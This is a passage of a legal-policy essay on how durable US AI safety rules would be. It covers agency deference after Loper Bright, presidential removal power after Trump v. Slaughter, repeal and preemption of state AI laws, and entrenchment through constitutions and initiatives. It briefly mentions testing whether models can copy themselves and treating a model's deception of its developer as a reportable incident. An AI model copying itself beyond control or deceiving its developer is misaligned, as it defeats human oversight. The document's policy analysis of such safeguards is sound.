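Congress had much weaker authority to pass the Respect for Marriage Act than it has to regulate AI. The commerce power probably doesn't reach marriage, and Congress's power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment in this area depends largely on *Obergefell*. Its power to regulate AI doesn't depend on a court ruling.

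### Duties that an agency writes

Congress often states a broad duty and leaves an agency to fill in the details. The Supreme Court made this riskier in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal fisheries agency had made the owners of herring boats pay up to about $710 a day for the observers who monitored their catch. The statute let the agency put observers on boats but did not clearly require these owners to pay for them. Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, federal judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron*, six to three. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from the agency's view.

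Suppose Congress required AI developers to "take adequate precautions against loss of control", and an agency decided that this included testing whether a model can copy itself to other computers. Before 2024, a developer that sued would have had to show that the agency's reading was unreasonable. Now it only has to persuade a judge that a different reading is better. If Congress had written the copying test into the statute, the developer could dispute only what the test involves.

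AI changes faster than Congress legislates, so a detailed statute goes out of date. Congress may instead expressly give an agency discretion, as the majority in *Loper Bright* accepted. Judges then check only that the agency stays within the limits Congress set and reasons sensibly. A statute could therefore require developers to test whether their models can copy themselves, hack or help with biological weapons, and direct the agency to choose the tests and update them each year. Under California's more cautious SB 53, a state department recommends changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

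The law should be clearest about the agency's most drastic powers, because under the major questions doctrine judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using a loosely worded provision to push power companies away from coal. An order keeping a frontier model off the market could easily count as a major question, so a law meant to allow such orders should explicitly authorise them.

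Congress can repair most losses of this kind because they come from courts reading a statute narrowly. If a judge rules that "adequate precautions" does not include the copying test, Congress can add the test to the statute. It could probably also restore *Chevron*, since the majority that overruled it relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, an ordinary statute from 1946. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to do so in 2024, but Congress has not passed it. Justice Clarence Thomas would probably vote to strike down such a law, because he has argued that *Chevron* also violated the separation of powers.

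The end of *Chevron* hurts safety rules, but it also weakens the FTC's preemption theory, because judges now owe the commission no deference on whether a state AI law makes companies deceive people. *Loper Bright* poses little threat to the state safety laws, because it concerns federal agencies and because legislators wrote the laws' main duties directly into the text.

### A regulator the President can dismiss

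Legislators who worry that a president might favour AI companies may want a regulator that the President cannot control. In the past, Congress created such bodies through removal protection, a rule that lets the President dismiss an official only for stated reasons. The FTC was the model. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the 1914 statute that created the commission allows dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court upheld that protection, reasoning that the FTC did not exercise executive power.

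In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying only that keeping them was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to one President, who must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. Roberts considered the FTC's work executive, including writing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing companies for penalties. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the ruling "egregiously wrong" and argued that 140 years of practice supported Congress, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

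Re-enacting the FTC's protection against dismissal would achieve nothing, because the protection was already a statute and failed when the Court read the Constitution differently. Roberts wrote that the power to dismiss officials is "as much outside Congress's control" as the power to grant pardons. The 1914 wording is now unenforceable and could take effect again only if the Court overruled *Slaughter*.

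Roberts also gave little weight to Slaughter's point that Congress had designed many agencies on the assumption that *Humphrey's Executor* was sound. He replied that Congress may have relied on the decision to take more power for itself, but that this was not a legitimate reason to keep the precedent. The reliance argument for the Respect for Marriage Act is stronger, because the Act's findings are about married couples who planned their lives around *Obergefell*.

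The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. In *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four to let her stay in office while the lawsuit continues. The majority held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. It also held that the removal protection itself is constitutional, because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress had kept free of presidential control. Roberts described the nation's tradition of central banking as "protected from political interference" (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

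An AI regulator could not easily use that exception. No early Congress created anything like one, and approving or blocking models looks much more like the FTC's work than setting interest rates. The justices relied on history rather than the importance of the subject, which would weaken any argument that AI, like money, is too dangerous to leave to electoral politics.

The regulators in the current proposals would sit inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary already answers to the President, so *Slaughter* changes little for them. It does rule out a stronger alternative, an independent commission with power to write safety rules and penalise developers. Presidential control can also make regulation stricter, as when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. But a later president could drop a safety programme just as quickly. In *Supreme Court Rules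 “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn expects policy at the formerly independent agencies to change more between administrations.

Congress could probably still set up an independent board to study AI incidents, test models that developers submit voluntarily, and publish what it learns. Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited an earlier ruling on bodies whose work is "of an investigative and informative nature" in aid of Congress. The board could not order a company to stop. Whether it could demand documents is less clear, because Roberts listed investigating businesses among the FTC's powers but stressed its ability to enforce the law against them. The Court also did not decide what happens to protections for ordinary civil servants, including the technical staff who would run the tests.

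Congress can also make a duty less dependent on the regulator. If a statute only forbids releasing a model without the regulator's approval, a president can replace an official who refuses with one who approves. But if the statute forbids releasing a model that fails a particular test, the release remains illegal whatever the new official thinks. Congress would then need to let somebody else enforce the ban, such as state attorneys general or people the model injures, as the AI LEAD Act would do for its liability rules.

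In a concurrence, Gorsuch objected that Congress gave the FTC and similar agencies broad powers when it believed they would be independent, and that the President now directs how they use them. He wants the Court to respond by limiting how much lawmaking power Congress may hand over. If a majority agreed, courts could strike down a vague instruction to an AI regulator as unconstitutional, as well as read it narrowly. Congress could then replace it with a law that specified the regulator's duties.

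*Slaughter* does not apply to state regulators, because it rests on a clause that concerns only the President. The governor, the attorney general and legislative leaders separately appoint the board members of California's privacy agency, so no single official controls it. The state could set up an AI safety regulator in the same way.

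## How easily can legislators repeal or override such a statute?

Legislators can repeal any ordinary statute, even one whose text forbids repeal. Congress moves slowly enough that a federal statute can outlast its public support by decades, but state AI laws are more vulnerable to repeal or override. Colorado's legislators repealed much of the state's AI Act in 2026 before it took effect, and Congress can stop states from enforcing their AI laws even if the states never repeal them.

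### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

Suppose California's legislators had ended SB 53, the state's AI safety law, with the sentence "No legislature may repeal this Act before 2040." The legislature of 2030 could still repeal the whole Act, including that sentence, by an ordinary majority, because it would have the same powers as the legislature of 2025. As Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature".

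That case also produced the main exception. In 1795 Georgia's legislators, nearly all of whom had taken bribes, sold some 35 million acres to land companies for about a cent and a half an acre. Voters threw them out, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. The Supreme Court held that Georgia could repeal the statute but could not take the land back from later buyers who had paid for it honestly. A legislature can therefore sell property or make a contract that its successors must honour. A law that makes a developer publish a safety framework does neither, so this exception would not prevent a later legislature from repealing it.

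Congress sometimes takes a milder approach, as in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which applies to later federal laws unless they explicitly exclude it by name. Such a clause can influence how judges read an unclear later law, but it cannot stop Congress from repealing or overriding it. In a 2012 case about drug sentences, the Court said that a later Congress could override a similar instruction from 1871 by clear implication.

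### What slows a repeal in Washington

A federal repeal is a bill, so it has to pass both chambers and get the President's signature. A president who supports the existing law can veto the repeal, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate.

Republicans met most of these obstacles when they tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In January 2016 they sent President Barack Obama a bill to repeal the law's main parts. Obama vetoed it, and the House's vote to override, 241 to 186, fell well short of two-thirds. In 2017, with a Republican president, they used a budget procedure called reconciliation, under which the Senate needs only a simple majority. The repeal still failed, 49 to 51, because three Republican senators voted against it. By then about 20 million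 people had gained insurance under the law, and many stood to lose it.

AI safety requirements have few defenders of that kind. Patients know which law pays for their operations, but people saved from a catastrophe by a safety requirement will never find out. The people with the clearest stake in keeping the rules may be those who earn a living from them, such as the auditors Illinois will require from 2028. Developers that have already paid to comply may also stop fighting the rules.

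The 60-vote threshold is only a Senate rule, which a majority can change. Majorities dropped it for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

The political scientist Jordan Ragusa tracked repeals of landmark federal laws from 1951 to 2006, and later extended the record back to 1877 with Nathaniel Birkhead. They found that repeals are most likely when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority. That happened in 1893, when Democrats gained control of Congress and the White House together for the first time since before the Civil War. The next year they repealed most of the federal laws protecting Black voters at elections.

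Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied amendments to major laws, which are more common than outright repeals, and found that laws passed under divided government were more likely to be changed later. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003, and found that programmes were more at risk once the party balance in Congress had shifted from what it was when they began. These findings don't give the odds for a particular law, but they suggest that a codified rule is most at risk just after an election changes who is in charge.

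Legislators can also repeal a statute quickly. In July 1988, Congress added insurance against very large medical bills to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. Many retirees objected to the extra tax that paid for it, and Congress repealed most of the law less than eighteen months later.

### How Congress repealed DOMA

The Defense of Marriage Act, which barred federal recognition of same-sex marriages, passed by unusually large majorities. Representative Bob Barr introduced it on May 7, 1996. The House passed it 342 to 67 on July 12, and the Senate passed it 85 to 14 on September 10. President Bill Clinton signed it on September 21. About two-thirds of the House Democrats who voted supported it, as did Joe Biden, then a senator.

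Public opinion changed much faster than the statute did. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022. A Senate committee approved a repeal bill by ten votes to eight in November 2011, but the full Senate never voted on it, and Republicans controlled the House. The Supreme Court acted before Congress did, ending section 3 on June 26, 2013, and making section 2 unenforceable exactly two years later.

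Congress repealed DOMA through the Respect for Marriage Act, which President Biden signed on December 13, 2022. DOMA had been on the books for 26 years and entirely unenforceable for the last seven. It took *Dobbs*, and the worry that the Court might revive DOMA, to get the repeal through the Senate.

The Respect for Marriage Act passed by much smaller margins than DOMA in both chambers, but the procedure that kept DOMA in place for so long now protects its replacement. Repeal would require a majority of the House, 60 senators under the current rules, and a willing president. Legislators would find repeal easier to vote for while *Obergefell* stands, because couples would lose very little immediately. The damage would come later, if the Court overruled *Obergefell* and the Act was no longer there to take its place.

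### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it while expressing reservations. The law dealt with discrimination in important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, rather than with catastrophe, but it is the clearest example so far of legislators abandoning an AI law.

The law was due to take effect at the beginning of February 2026. Legislators tried to amend it in their regular 2025 session, and again in a special session that Polis had called partly for that purpose. Cooper and colleagues recount that the legislators could agree only to delay it until June 30, 2026. In March 2026 a state working group announced a framework for a replacement.

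xAI sued on April 9, claiming among other things that the law interfered with its speech, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. Within days a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of the parties, according to HR Dive (2026). Once Colorado adopted either new rules or a new law, xAI would have 28 days to ask for an injunction or amend its complaint. The legislature had only a few weeks of its session left.

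In the second week of May it passed a replacement, SB 26-189. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by a digital privacy group that opposed the change, lists what the bill removed:

- the duty of care to avoid discrimination
- the requirement that companies using AI run risk management programmes
- the requirement that they assess the impact of their systems
- the duty to report to the attorney general

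Companies must still tell people when an automated system was used in an important decision about them. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision can correct wrong personal information and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. Many industries are exempt, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the original.

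The legislature repealed the original law before any court had ruled on whether it was constitutional. The lawsuit probably sped up the repeal more than it caused it, since the working group's framework came before the lawsuit and Polis had publicly supported a federal ban on state AI regulation.

The long delay before the law took effect also mattered. For two years companies could point to the costs they expected, while Coloradans did not yet have any rights under the law to lose. California's SB 53 gave companies much less time to do this because it took effect about three months after the governor signed it. Before New York's RAISE Act took effect, legislators dropped its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The audit requirement in Illinois will be open to the same pressure for another year.

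### How Congress can override a state law without repealing it

Congress cannot delete a state's statute, but it can preempt it, which makes the statute unenforceable for as long as the federal bar lasts.

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws came in 2025. The House put a ten-year moratorium into a large budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems. Forty state attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed it. Senators tried a five-year compromise, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

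Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a narrower version on June 4, 2026, in a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use. An explanatory document from Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013, the training data law that xAI is challenging, among the laws the draft would displace. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the document described the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", though the draft itself did not make that distinction.

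"Federalized" was a fair description of much of the draft, because it would have imposed many of the same duties nationally. Some of its rules were stricter than the states' own:

- Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months, and the auditors would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate as well as whether it followed them.
- A loss of control over a model could count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, which closes a gap in SB 53.

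Other rules were weaker. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and a model's deception of its developer would no longer count as an incident.

Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor for state AI laws into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify displacing the states. Both objections are stronger if the three-year limit turns out not to be temporary, which has happened before. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

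On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the proposal's AI safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid what *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) calls a "patchwork of state regulations". The revised version that Transformer compared with its rivals in December dropped that aim and would leave stronger state laws in force. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it.

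Under the June draft, codifying a court ruling could make it easier to challenge. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office states that the bar would not affect common law remedies or laws that apply to everybody, so the imaginary Maine ruling on AI developers' duty of care would survive. But if Maine's legislature had copied the rule into a statute about AI developers, a company could argue that the statute specifically regulated the development of models and was therefore unenforceable. The state could reply that the statute concerned the harm models do after release, and a judge would have to decide. Legislators could reduce this risk by adding a sentence that leaves the common law duty in place.

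### Putting a rule beyond legislators' reach

Legislators who fear a repeal can try to put a rule somewhere that a later majority cannot easily change it. Supporters of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 are a well-known example of legislators with this fear. The Act made Black Americans citizens and gave them the same rights as white citizens to make contracts, own property and go to court. Congress passed it over President Andrew Johnson's veto, but some supporters doubted that Congress had the power to do so, and many expected a later Congress to repeal it once the Southern states returned to Congress. Representative James Garfield warned the House that the law would last only until the other party came to power.

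Congress answered both worries with the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868, and it re-enacted the 1866 Act in 1870. The Democrats who repealed the election laws in 1894 left the core of the Act alone, and it is still in force. The amendment was less useful against judges, who read it narrowly for decades. Passing another amendment would also be extremely hard, since it normally takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

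State constitutions are easier to change. To add a right to marry, Virginia's legislature had to pass the amendment twice, with an election in between, and voters then had to approve it. McFall explains that the amendment bars the state from refusing a licence to two adults because of their sex, gender or race.

Virginia already had a statute protecting same-sex couples' right to marry, which a Republican governor signed in 2024. But the state's 2006 constitutional ban ranked above it, so the statute could not have saved the right if the Supreme Court had overruled *Obergefell*. Undoing the new amendment will require winning two rounds of votes in the legislature and then a referendum. The same rules protected the ban, which stayed in the constitution for twenty years.

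California legislators cannot amend or repeal a statute that voters passed by ballot initiative unless the voters approve the change or the initiative allows it. Proposition 24, the privacy law that voters adopted in 2020, lets a simple majority of legislators amend it, but only in ways that further its purpose. Proposition 22, which voters passed the same day, set working conditions for drivers at companies such as Uber and required a seven-eighths majority for changes.

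| Where the rule is | Who can change it | What can still override it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state statute | The legislature and governor | The state constitution, federal law |
| California initiative | The voters, or legislators within limits the initiative sets | The state constitution, federal law |
| Virginia's constitution | Two legislatures in turn, then the voters | Federal law |
| Ordinary federal statute | Congress and the President | The US Constitution |
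| US Constitution | Two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Nothing, but the Supreme Court interprets it |

An initiative could therefore protect California's AI safety requirements from state legislators, but not from Congress or from a ruling that publishing a safety framework is compelled speech.

### Why hard-to-change AI rules have a cost

A rule that is difficult to weaken is usually difficult to update. In 1986 Congress passed a law on the privacy of electronic messages that let investigators get emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Storage was expensive then, and few people kept old messages on a company's computers, but thirty years later nearly everyone did. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require a warrant, but the Senate never passed the bill, even though the 1986 law was an ordinary statute with no special protection against amendment.

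AI laws could go out of date much sooner. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing that SB 53 sets as its threshold, the law would not cover that model until the legislature changed the number, which it can do in any session. The June draft in Congress would have gone further by letting the Commerce Department write rules and requiring yearly recommendations on the definitions from 2028. But if California's voters had set SB 53's threshold in an initiative with no amendment clause, it would stay fixed until another statewide vote, and initiatives there normally go on the ballot only every other November.

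Entrenchment can also protect a weak rule. Uber, Lyft and other companies wrote Proposition 22 and spent about $200 million campaigning for it, after the legislature had passed a law that would have made many of their drivers employees. AI developers could likewise pay for an initiative that sets modest safety duties and makes them hard to strengthen.

A drafter can reduce both problems by entrenching the duty and letting legislators amend the details. An initiative could require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and let legislators change the thresholds and the list of tests by a simple majority as long as the changes further public safety. Judges would then decide which changes qualify. Proposition 103, a 1988 insurance initiative, set such a limit by allowing only amendments that furthered its purposes, and in 1995 California's highest court struck down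 an amendment that exempted one kind of insurer from its price controls. A court could also block an urgent new test if it decided that the test went beyond what voters had approved.
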